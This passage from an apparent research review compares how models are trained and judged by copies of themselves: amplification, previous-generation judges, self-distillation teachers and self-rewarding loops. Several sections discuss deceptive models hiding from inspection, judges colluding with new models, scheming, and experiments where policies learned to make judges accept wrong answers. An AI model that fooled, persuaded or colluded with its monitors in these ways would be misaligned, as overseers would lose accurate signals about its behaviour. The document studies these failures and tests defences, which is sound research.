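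The influence diagrams show the same difference. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of reward modelling, the agent's actions affect the situations people see, people's feedback on those situations trains a reward model, and the reward model sets the agent's later rewards. In the recursive version, earlier agents help produce the feedback, but the arrows from the new agent's actions to the feedback process remain.

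### A toy model of a bad habit

A small calculation shows how much can depend on which copy the overseer consults. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment.

Suppose that the model can answer in a good style or in a bad style T, in which it sounds confident and leaves out awkward figures. The overseer consults a copy that uses T with probability q. The more often the copy uses T, the more normal it looks to the overseer, so T earns an approval of 2q while the good style always earns 1. T therefore does better whenever q is above one half. The policy itself uses T with probability p, and each update adds the difference in approval to the log-odds of T:

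ln(p / (1 − p)) ← ln(p / (1 − p)) + 2q − 1

The policy starts at p = 0.3. If the overseer consults the current copy, then q = p, T earns only 0.6, and five updates bring p down to about 0.01. But suppose that a few unlucky batches first push p up to 0.6. What happens next depends on the copy:

| Copy consulted after the drift | p after 1 update | p after 5 updates | p after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
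| Current | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Frozen at 0.3, before the drift | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Frozen at 0.6, during the drift | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Frozen at 0.6, refreshed after 5 updates | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With a current copy in the overseer, the brief drift makes T permanent. The policy's approval also rises towards 2, twice what the good style can receive, so training would seem to be going well to anyone watching the scores. A copy from before the drift still gives T an approval of 0.6, which moves the policy back towards the good style. A copy from during the drift gives T 1.2, which reinforces it. T's advantage over the good style is then 0.2 per update, and the refresh raises it to 0.61.

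The timing of a refresh can determine whether T wins. When the copy frozen at 0.3 is bringing the policy back down, p is still just above one half after one update, so T would win if the copy were refreshed then. After two updates p is 0.40 and a refresh is safe. A bad snapshot can also make a good policy worse. If the policy has recovered to 0.3 but the overseer still consults the copy frozen at 0.6, p climbs to 0.49 after four updates and 0.54 after five, so T wins if the refresh comes after the fifth update but not if it comes after the fourth.

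An averaged copy protects against short drifts. Suppose q starts at 0.3 and moves a tenth of the way towards p at each update. Noise would have to hold p at 0.6 for 11 updates to bring q above one half. If q moved a thousandth of the way per update, which is comparable to the horizon in the 2018 experiments, it would take about 1,100 updates. A much shorter drift barely changes the average, but a long one shifts it, and it is then slow to recover. As with target networks, the lag affects only which resting point training reaches, p = 0 or p = 1, and does not move either point.

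If the model imitated the overseer instead, T could spread only through the overseer's own answers. Suppose the copies use T 60% of the time and the person repeats it in half of those cases. A model that learned to match the overseer's answers would use T 30% of the time, and its successor 15%. If the person repeated it every time, T would stay at 60% in each generation.

### Inspecting the model when the target changes

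In the toy model, the damage comes from accepting a bad snapshot. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a way to check new snapshots, called intermittent oversight. The model learns by imitating a person helped by a copy of itself. Whenever the copy changes, a person with access to a previous version of the model inspects the new one for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. This person uses tools to examine the model's internal workings and tests it on inputs designed to provoke failures. If the model fails, the developers can repair it or try another approach before it becomes part of the next overseer.

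This guards the inheritance path. Because every change of target comes with an inspection, the overseer is always at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger also points out limits to this guarantee. The model can become stronger than its targets if it compresses the work of a person and several copies into one fast network, and the scheme needs this compression to compete with other ways of training. Even a weaker model may be able to hide its deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

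The inspections also have to be frequent. Once a model has become deceptive it may hide it, so the best chance of catching the deception is when it first appears. If training changes the model gradually, there will usually be a recent version that passed inspection. A person helped by that version can examine the ones saved since, using binary search to find where the deception began. This could fail if the model's ability jumps suddenly, since the last trusted version might be too weak to understand the next.

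Hubinger suggests that it may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia, which here means that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the overseer would say, and not by the output's consequences. A myopic model would have no reason to oversimplify its subanswers to get easier labels later.

A second version of the proposal uses the inspection as a training signal. The model learns both to imitate the overseer and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the overseer assigns to it. This pushes training towards models that pass, but it also means the model could again learn to persuade the overseer that it is safe. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may find an internal pattern that the inspector misreads as harmless and reinforce it for scoring well. Keeping the inspection separate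 from training avoids this direct pressure, at the risk that no model ever passes and the project stalls.

### The previous generation as judge

Developers of large models face a similar choice when they use one model to judge another. People cannot check every output, so a cheaper model scores outputs during training or monitors them in use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that the previous generation, which its developers have already aligned, should judge the new system. The paper calls this bootstrapping.

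The idea is older than that paper. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers could use weaker, trusted systems to build stronger ones in steps, so that no step puts the systems in conditions very different from those they were tested in. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a research programme that follows this pattern. Instances of Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the work each round, and the plan requires that the first agent is not scheming.

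When the previous generation is the judge, changes to the new model's weights cannot change the judge's weights, which rules out the parameter path. The new model can still influence the judge through the persuasion path, because the judge reads what the new model writes. The scheme relies on the inheritance path, which is meant to carry good judgement from one generation to the next.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports bootstrapping only as a first line of defence, which aims to prevent misalignment, because an aligned judge can be expected to try its best. A second line of defence has to limit the harm if alignment has failed, so it is unsafe to assume that the judge is aligned. A misaligned judge might collude with the new model by letting its bad behaviour pass.

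One answer is to use judges too weak to collude, after testing how well they understand their own situation and reason strategically. Stronger judges need a different test, in which developers construct examples of bad behaviour and check that the judge flags them. This is promising because collusion has to be reliable to succeed. A judge that flags a behaviour only half the time has a 99.9% chance of flagging it at least once in ten independent occurrences, which should be enough to expose the new model or train the behaviour away.

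The constructed examples must look real, so the paper suggests making them by changing real outputs slightly. The test can still fail if the judge and the new model coordinate on some feature that the examples lack. Rewording the outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them would make such coordination harder. Two models from the same developer may share much of their training data, which probably makes it easier for them to coordinate on the same feature.

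### Do errors build up from one generation to the next?

The main objection to both generation-by-generation amplification and bootstrapping is that each new model inherits its judge's errors. On this view, a model can hardly be better aligned than the judge that trained it and will probably be worse, because training also rewards whatever the judge mistakes for good behaviour.

Errors can multiply even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a person asks ten subquestions, the copies get 1% of them wrong, and a single wrong subanswer makes the verdict wrong. About 9.6% of the labels are then wrong. If the next generation reproduces these errors and its overseer again asks ten questions, the figure rises to 63%. This is a worst case, with no checking and no second opinions. In *Prize for probable problems*, a call for criticism of the approach, Christiano lists errors that amplification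 makes worse and that are hard to control among the obstacles that might make it fail.

Other errors stay hidden because they do no harm at first. A judge may have learned a standard that matches human wishes in ordinary circumstances but not in unusual ones. Each generation learns this standard faithfully and passes its predecessor's inspection. Eventually one generation is capable enough to bring about the unusual circumstances, and a fault that was present from the first generation becomes visible.

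AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, also learned from a stronger version of itself, its network combined with a search through possible moves. Christiano and colleagues stress that AlphaZero had an external objective, whereas in amplification the objective exists only in the way the person splits questions and combines answers. The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, so a mistake shared by its network and its search would eventually make it lose games. The lookups in the 2018 experiments provided some outside correction, but a chain of judges gets such correction only where people can check the results for themselves.

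One reply from supporters of these schemes is that random errors can be outvoted. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines copies of a person who each turn destructive on one day in a million, and hopes to combine them into a group that does so on one day in a billion. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of three copies would fail on only about three days in a trillion.

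However, copies of one model are likely to fail on the same inputs, and voting does not help if a situation makes every copy destructive. Voting can even increase the error rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy independently errs 70% of the time, a majority of three errs 78% of the time.

Another reply is that later generations may be better aligned than earlier ones. A more capable model can be better at finding inputs on which it would misbehave, and developers can add those inputs to its successor's training. This helps with failures that somebody would recognise on seeing them, but it helps less with a flaw in the standard used to judge behaviour, because the model that searches for failures applies the same standard.

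A third reply reduces what each model must pass on to the next. The judge doesn't need to know what people want in every strange circumstance, as long as it and its successors are trying to help and leave people in control. A model in such a circumstance could then ask them. Whether this willingness to accept correction, known as corrigibility, would repair itself from one round to the next is a separate question. Supporters of this reply also argue that harmful aims come from particular pressures in training, so a process without those pressures should not add new harmful aims. Even if they are right, such a process wouldn't remove aims that were there at the start.

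A rough formula shows what the disagreement turns on. Let e be the share of a generation's judgements that are wrong, r the number of errors in the next generation for each error in this one, and s the share of new errors that each round adds. For small error rates,

e ← re + s

If r is below 1, the error rate settles at s/(1 − r), which is 2% when r = 0.5 and s = 1%. With the same s, the rate grows by one percentage point each round if r is 1, and by more each round if r is above 1. Critics expect r to be at least 1, while supporters expect checking to bring it below 1. In the example with ten subquestions, r is close to 10 without any checks, so the overseer would have to catch more than nine in ten wrong subanswers to bring r below 1.

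## Self-distillation with a frozen, an averaged or a current teacher

The experiments on iterated amplification used an averaged copy but did not compare it with a current or a frozen one. Self-distillation makes that comparison possible in large language models. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question unaided, and the teacher sees extra information, such as the solution, while it assesses the student's answer. Training then moves the student towards the teacher. Researchers can give the teacher the student's current weights, its starting weights or a running average of its weights, and keep everything else the same. Several groups made this comparison in 2026, and they disagree about which teacher works best.

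### One model as teacher and student

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. In on-policy self-distillation, the student first answers a question x. The training code then runs the same answer through the teacher, with a hint f added to the question, and notes the probabilities that the teacher gives at each position. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers and not from answers that an expert or the teacher wrote. At each position, training reduces

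KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π̄(· | x, f, h) )

where π is the student, π̄ is the teacher and h is what the student has written up to that point. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two agree.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for a Python function returning the numbers from 1 to n. Its answer includes n, and the feedback says that n should be left out. The teacher is the same model with this feedback in its prompt, and its probabilities differ from the student's mainly where the answer went wrong. Suppose the student gives the wrong and right tokens there a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. Each token's credit is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's,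 which is −0.92 for the wrong token and 0.47 for the right one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, would instead give the whole function a single score.

In self-distillation, as in amplification, a model with help, here a hint, trains the same model without it. A stop-gradient on the teacher's output prevents the update from training the model to ignore the hint, but a teacher that uses the student's current weights still changes with every update.

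Besides the current, frozen and averaged teachers, Hübotter and colleagues tried an interpolated one. It combines the predictions of the frozen and the current model, so that a token's probability is proportional to

(frozen probability)^(1 − α) × (current probability)^α

An averaged teacher needs memory for a second set of weights. The interpolated teacher needs an extra run through the frozen model at each step.

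### How a hint can accumulate

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why the choice of the teacher's weights matters. Suppose the student starts out answering without checking its answer half of the time. The hint raises the log-odds of this habit by 0.5 in whichever copy receives it, so the original model with the hint shows the habit 62% of the time. Each update moves the student's log-odds a tenth of the way towards the teacher's.

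| Teacher | Frequency of the habit after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 62% |
| Interpolated, α = 0.01 | 62% |
| Averaged, τ = 0.01 | 71% |
| Moved 40% of the way to the student every 10 updates | 86% |
| Averaged, τ = 0.05 | 88% |
| Replaced by the student every 10 updates | 96% |
| Current | 99% |

With a frozen teacher, the student ends up behaving as the original model would with the hint. An updated teacher starts from what the student has already learned, and the hint then adds another 0.5. The habit therefore keeps growing towards 100% in the last five rows, though at different speeds.

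With an averaged, current or regularly refreshed teacher, the student converges only when the hint no longer changes the model's behaviour. Real hints usually lose their effect, since a solution adds little for a model that can already solve the problem. The interpolated teacher stays close to the frozen one because the original model always has most of the weight in the interpolation.

Repeating the hint can help or harm the student, depending on whether the student learns a sound method or a bad habit from it. This may explain the conflicting results, since refreshing the teacher would help when the student has improved on the original model and hurt when it has drifted into error.

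### Tasks on which an updated teacher did better

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher, each shown a worked demonstration, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A frozen teacher gave stable training but consistently weaker results, because it did not reflect what the student had learned. Training diverged with a current teacher. They attribute this to small random changes in the student's probabilities, which also changed the teacher and were then reinforced by it. An averaged teacher was stable and gave the best final performance. They tried averaging rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

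Hübotter and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B on 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The hints were error messages, failed tests and the student's successful solutions to the same problem. Before this training, the model solved 27.9% of the problems. The researchers did three 90-step training runs with each kind of teacher, using a rate of 0.01 for both averaging and interpolation.

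| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Averaged | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Interpolated | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training with the current teacher eventually diverged. Each of the three lagged teachers beat it by more than 12 points, and they were within two points of each other. The frozen and averaged teachers differed by half a point in best accuracy, which is less than the frozen teacher's standard error of 0.7. Their difference in average accuracy is clearer, at 0.9 points with standard errors of 0.2.

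Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the teacher improves along with the student. This plausibly explains the averaged teacher's small lead, but it fits the interpolated teacher less well, because that teacher, the most successful one, was almost frozen. By their formula, if the current model gives a token ten times the probability that the frozen model does, a rate of 0.01 raises the token's weight by only about 2%.

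The clearest case for averaging comes from *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains assistants to pass on the personal details that a task requires and withhold the rest. Two teachers share the same weights, but one is given reasons for sharing the permitted details and the other is given reasons for withholding the forbidden ones. A response counts as a complete success if it contains every required detail and no forbidden one. Before training, 36.2% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's responses met this standard.

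The figure rose to 55.3% with averaged teachers at a rate of 0.001. Fixed and interpolated teachers both reached 47.1%, and current teachers made performance deteriorate after a few passes through the data. The test had only 73 tasks, with five responses each, so averaged teachers had 202 successes out of 365 and fixed teachers had 172. Slowing the averaging rate to 0.0001 gave 48.8%, while raising it to 0.01 gave the best score, 58.6%, but made training less stable.

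Nearly all of the gain from averaging came from the model withholding forbidden details more often. It avoided all of them in 85.2% of responses with averaged teachers and 74.0% with fixed ones, but it included every required detail slightly less often, in 64.1% against 65.2%. With a larger fixed teacher of 32 billion parameters, complete successes reached 51.2%, which was higher than with the small fixed teachers but lower than with the small averaged ones. *It Takes Two* attributes the remaining gap to the mismatch between the large model's predictions and the student's way of writing.

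### Tasks on which a frozen teacher did better

Some models refuse dangerous requests in English but comply with the same requests in Bengali or Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tried to transfer the English safeguards to other languages. The student sees a request in one of the training languages. The teacher also sees the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the other language. Qin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of harmful requests in ten languages, and on general knowledge and school mathematics in several languages.

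| Teacher | Attack success, MultiJail | Attack success, PKU-SafeRLHF | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Averaged, 0.01 | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Averaged, 0.02 | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Averaged, 0.05 | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

At a rate of 0.05, MultiJail attacks succeeded more often than they had before training. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student's changes corrupt the safeguards the teacher is supposed to pass on. But unusable answers also count as successful attacks, so some of the rise may reflect garbled text rather than dangerous advice. The drop in general knowledge suggests that the model was deteriorating more broadly.

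*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, which found that averaging at 0.05 did more harm than a fixed teacher, explains in more detail what goes wrong. The study first measured how a hint changes a model's reasoning. It used 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. Without a hint, the model was right 30% of the time, and its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe". When the prompt included a full solution, the model was right 98% of the time, and its responses averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 expressions of doubt.

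The short responses are correct, but they depend on a solution that the student will not have. To test whether their style does harm, the study trained the model on 800 correct responses written with access to the solution. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When it was trained instead on 800 correct responses written without the solution, it scored 51.0%. Both sets had correct answers, so the damage came from the style of reasoning. The study also used GRPO with a penalty on ten common expressions of doubt. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports the view that expressing doubt helps the model notice its mistakes.

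The study suggests that this loss of doubt reinforces itself when the teacher is averaged. The evidence is indirect. Responses shortened faster than with a fixed teacher, as expected from such a feedback loop, but the study did not measure the loop separately.

A fixed teacher avoids the loop, but the student still learns the confidence the teacher gets from the hint. With a fixed teacher that saw full solutions, the same model's AIME score fell by about 40%.

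Greater confidence doesn't always hurt accuracy. In chemistry, self-distillation also shortened responses and removed expressions of doubt, but accuracy rose. The study attributes the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the range of problems. The chemistry questions fall into six types, while the mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems and the tests use new ones. With up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly brought Qwen3-8B to high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to lower its training score relative to GRPO.

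### Is the student's drift improvement or error?

The proposed explanation fits these results reasonably well. In the programming and privacy tasks, tests or labels from outside the model corrected the student, and the original model was far from perfect even with hints, so a later copy could be a better teacher. *It Takes Two* measured its teachers directly and found that their combined success rate on the training tasks rose over the first several passes through the data. In the multilingual task, the original model already had the safeguards the student was meant to learn, so refreshing the teacher could add little. In mathematics, the hints taught overconfidence along with sound methods, and refreshing the teacher reinforced both.

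The same drift can improve results on one test and worsen them on another. In the multilingual study, averaging at 0.01 slightly improved safety on PKU-SafeRLHF but reduced it on MultiJail. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a similar split when they trained a model on science questions. With averaging at 0.05, the model scored 72.3% on questions like those in training, compared with 69.5% with a frozen teacher. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, it scored 57.4% with averaging and 61.6% with the frozen teacher.

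Wang and colleagues also prove that a hinted teacher generally changes the model more than is needed to reach the same success rate. For any given success rate, some policy reaches it with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. The teacher's target usually lies further away, because the hint also favours a particular wording or line of reasoning over others that would work equally well. These extra changes may damage other abilities without affecting the score on the training task.

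A more serious problem for the explanation is that the timing of refreshes matters as well as the content of the drift. In training on mathematics, Wang and colleagues compared continuous averaging with refreshes every ten steps:

| Teacher | AIME | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.71% | 67.43% |
| Frozen | 56.42% | 71.88% |
| Replaced by the student every 10 steps | 57.50% | 72.94% |
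| Averaged, 0.05 | 34.38% | 65.34% |
| Moved 40% of the way to the student every 10 steps | 55.00% | 71.84% |

Ten steps of averaging at 0.05 replace about 40% of the teacher's weights, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The last two teachers therefore absorb the student's changes at nearly the same pace, and in the calculation with the accumulating hint they end at 88% and 86%. If only the content of the drift mattered, their scores should be similar, but they differ by 6.5 points. The teacher that the student replaced completely every ten steps passed on drift faster than either and scored highest.

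Wang and colleagues argue that a continuously updated teacher passes on the student's momentary fluctuations, which training then reinforces at every token. At averaging rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the student's predictions became more uncertain late in training and the gap between teacher and student widened. Refreshing the teacher periodically keeps the target fixed long enough for the student to fit it, much as a target network does in Q-learning.

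Averaging also smooths out fluctuations, while a full refresh copies whatever noise the student has at that moment, and their argument does not account for this difference. The comparison has no error ranges, and AIME alone accounts for 4.1 of the 6.5 points. Full refreshes beat a frozen teacher by only about one point, although they do so on all five benchmarks.

Updating the teacher somewhat helped in the programming and privacy tasks, but current teachers failed there too. An explanation therefore has to address both whether the student's changes are worth passing on and whether the training loop stays stable while passing them on. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* separates these two questions. On this view, a frozen teacher is the safest choice for stability, but it can't pass on anything the student has discovered since it was frozen.

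The explanation is also easier to apply after an experiment than before one. None of these studies predicted the best refresh rate from an independent measure of whether the student's drift was an improvement. A stricter test would be to save several copies of the student during training, give each the same hints, and check which one teaches a fresh student to do best on problems outside the training set.

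### Choosing an averaging rate

How much of the teacher gets replaced depends on both the averaging rate and the number of updates. Hübotter and colleagues averaged at a rate of 0.01 for 90 steps, which leaves the starting weights with a 40% share of the teacher. *It Takes Two* trained on 590 tasks in batches of two, with 30 passes through the data, or 8,850 updates. At its slowest rate, 0.0001, the starting weights make up 41% of the teacher at the end. These two rates differ by a factor of a hundred but replace about the same share of the teacher, and both gave only a small gain over a frozen one. At 0.001, almost nothing of the starting weights remains after 8,850 updates, and the gain was much larger. This comparison is rough because the studies also differ in how far each update moves the student, and because *It Takes Two* kept the best model from each run, which may have come before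 the end.

The best rate varies between tasks, even for one model and one method. Wang and colleagues found that, among the averaging rates, 0.01 gave the best overall results for mathematics, while a frozen teacher was best for tool use, where the model has to choose the right software command. An engineer therefore has to try several rates and should also test on tasks unlike the training task, since a fast rate can look good when tested only on the training task.

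The risk grows when training moves from one subject to the next. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With an averaged teacher at a rate of 0.05, performance collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. A frozen teacher avoided a complete collapse, but accuracy on tool use still ended at 9.9%, well below the original model's. A model trained with GRPO learned mathematics and science more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

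### Influence that a frozen teacher leaves open

A frozen teacher closes the parameter path but leaves the persuasion path open. The teacher judges each token given what the student has already written, so the student's writing can still affect the teacher's predictions. In amplification by imitation, by contrast, the overseer answers without seeing the model's answer.

Hübotter and colleagues measured a related effect before any training. They asked the model to solve programming problems again with test results and a successful solution in its prompt, and it succeeded 42.5% of the time. Adding the student's earlier attempt to the prompt lowered success to 39.3% and raised the share of new answers that produced the same test output as that attempt from 10.1% to 30.0%. Students also learned less when the teacher's prompt included the attempt, reaching 44.5% instead of 48.3%. Leaving the attempt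 out is therefore an easy safeguard, although the teacher still sees the student's text as it assesses each token.

The student can also influence the hints. In this programming experiment, the successful solutions in the teacher's prompt came from the student, so they could improve during training even when the teacher's weights stayed fixed. This may help explain how a student with a frozen teacher reached 48.8%, above the 42.5% that the original model scored with such hints.

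Changes in the hints can also limit how much responses shorten. When *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a fixed teacher, responses shortened sharply and then grew slightly longer. The paper attributes the later increase to the teacher becoming less confident, because the student's solutions, which served as hints, had become about 900 tokens shorter and therefore less informative.

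Some faults come from the hint given to the teacher, so they remain whichever copy of the model is used as the teacher. Students trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began an answer with a phrase such as "Based on the text", although only the teacher had seen a text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely fixed this. Qin and colleagues found a more serious problem when they gave the teacher ready-made refusals as hints. The general knowledge score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, which they attribute to the student learning a shortcut from the refusals.

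Whether training rewards the student for influencing the teacher depends on how engineers calculate the gradient. The usual update takes the text so far as given and adjusts only the probabilities of the next token. A fuller calculation also accounts for the effect of earlier tokens on later disagreement, by adding a term that makes a passage less likely if the student and the teacher disagree strongly after it. As long as the two still differ, this term favours text after which the hint makes little difference, whether or not that text leads to a correct answer. Both Hübotter and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues tried the fuller calculation, found no measurable benefit and kept the simpler one, which doesn't create this incentive.

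## Models graded by copies of themselves

A teacher in self-distillation assesses an answer token by token, but a copy of the model can also grade the answer as a whole. The model writes several answers to a question, the copy scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Once the loop is running, it needs no human labels. The parameter path is open if training the model also changes the copy's weights. The persuasion path is open either way, because the copy reads the answers it grades.

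### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loop. Developers usually trained a separate reward model on people's preferences and then froze it. Yuan and colleagues saw this as a bottleneck, because a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model, so they used one model both to write responses and to grade them.

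They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round after that had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new questions.
2. The model under training wrote four answers to each.
3. The same model graded every answer three times on a scale up to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The best and worst answers to each question formed a pair. The model learned to prefer the better one through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

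All the grading in a round came before the training, so the judge's weights stayed fixed during the round and were replaced with the policy's new weights between rounds.

After the initial fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time. This rose to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, although it saw no new examples of grading. It agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time before self-rewarding, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two.

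That test used a fixed set of human-written answers, so it could not show whether the judge had become more likely to overrate the model's own answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and graders often mistake length for quality. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their loop allows reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their main results also compare each round with earlier rounds, not with a run that kept the first judge, so they don't show that refreshing the judge helped.

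*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tried the same kind of loop with a separate model, AutoJ-6B, as the judge. Results on two tests of instruction-following were about as good as with self-judging. But language models also graded both tests, so a weakness shared by all these judges would not have shown up.

A copy can also supply a reward without giving a grade. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained chemistry models on pairs of opposite tasks, such as describing a molecule and reconstructing a molecule from its description. The model writes a description, which is the only input given to a copy that stays fixed while the model trains. The model's reward is the average log-probability the copy assigns to each token of the original molecule. The two tasks then swap, and both the model and the copy start the next phase with the new weights.

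The original molecule gives this loop an outside check that a plain grade lacks. The model could still cheat by putting the molecule's notation in the description, which would let the copy recover the molecule perfectly. Kong and colleagues prevent this with a reward for correct format that outweighs the other rewards. A subtler failure could occur if the model and its copy share a misconception, because the copy could then recover the right molecule from a wrong description.

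### Training a model to persuade its judge

Zhou's study, in which acceptance rose to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, used a loop much like Yuan and colleagues'. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 mathematics questions, and each training pair consisted of an accepted answer and a rejected one. The judge was therefore updated between rounds.

Refreshing the judge did not cause the inflation. The main before-and-after figures appear to span a single round, in which every verdict used for training came from the starting weights. If so, the model had learned to persuade a judge that was in effect frozen. The test with a judge kept at its original weights supports this, and larger models gave similar results. The share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter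 model. The judge that was strictest at the start ended up accepting the most wrong answers. The newly accepted answers were neatly set out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

The effect appears even without training, when the weights don't change and the parameter path can't contribute. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. When Zhou picked the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

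A short formula shows when a model is most exposed. Let A be the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between acceptance and accuracy is

(1 − A)F − AM

F cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − A. With accuracy at 20%, the gap could be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured about 74. With written reasoning restored, accuracy was about 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was about 9. A self-judging model therefore has the most to gain from persuasion on tasks it usually gets wrong.

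Zhou then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family, as both policy and judge. The five runs differed only in their random seeds. Zhou also gave the wrong answers from the first three runs to Qwen3-4B, which was not used in the training.

| Run | Answers accepted by the Gemma judge | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
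| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | Not tested |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | Not tested |

Acceptance rose in three of the five runs, and accuracy barely changed in any of them. When the Gemma judge became easier to fool, the Qwen judge did too. The answers also grew longer in these runs, unlike in the Qwen experiment, so length is not a reliable warning sign. Whether a short training run finds the persuasive answers seems to depend on chance, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a self-judging loop is safe.

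### Errors that judges share

A frozen copy has the same origin as the policy and probably shares many of its blind spots. A judge from another model family might have different ones. Zhou tested this by showing several judges the wrong answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The figures come from one of three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
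| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

The outside judges also became easier to fool, although the Llama judge changed much less than the policy's own model. Requiring all three families to agree was hardly better than using the Llama judge alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92) would have been accepted by all three. The actual figure was 55%, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

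Zhou's explanation is that judges who are shown an answer respond mostly to how plausible it looks. If each judge accepts more plausible answers more often, training that makes wrong answers more plausible will make every judge more likely to accept them. Combining the judges' votes does not prevent this, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

Using other judges during training did not solve the problem either. A Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge with fixed weights ended with a gap of about 40 points between acceptance and accuracy, which is smaller than the gap under self-judging but still large. When judges from all three model families had to agree before an answer earned a reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen3-14B judge, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training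 against several judges had apparently taught the policy to persuade judges in general.

The previous generation of a model probably shares more of the new model's errors than a judge from another developer would, which matters for plans to use the previous generation as the judge.

### Solving the problem before grading it

The most effective remedy Zhou tested was to make the judge produce its own answer without relying on the policy's. When the judge was only told to solve the problem before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

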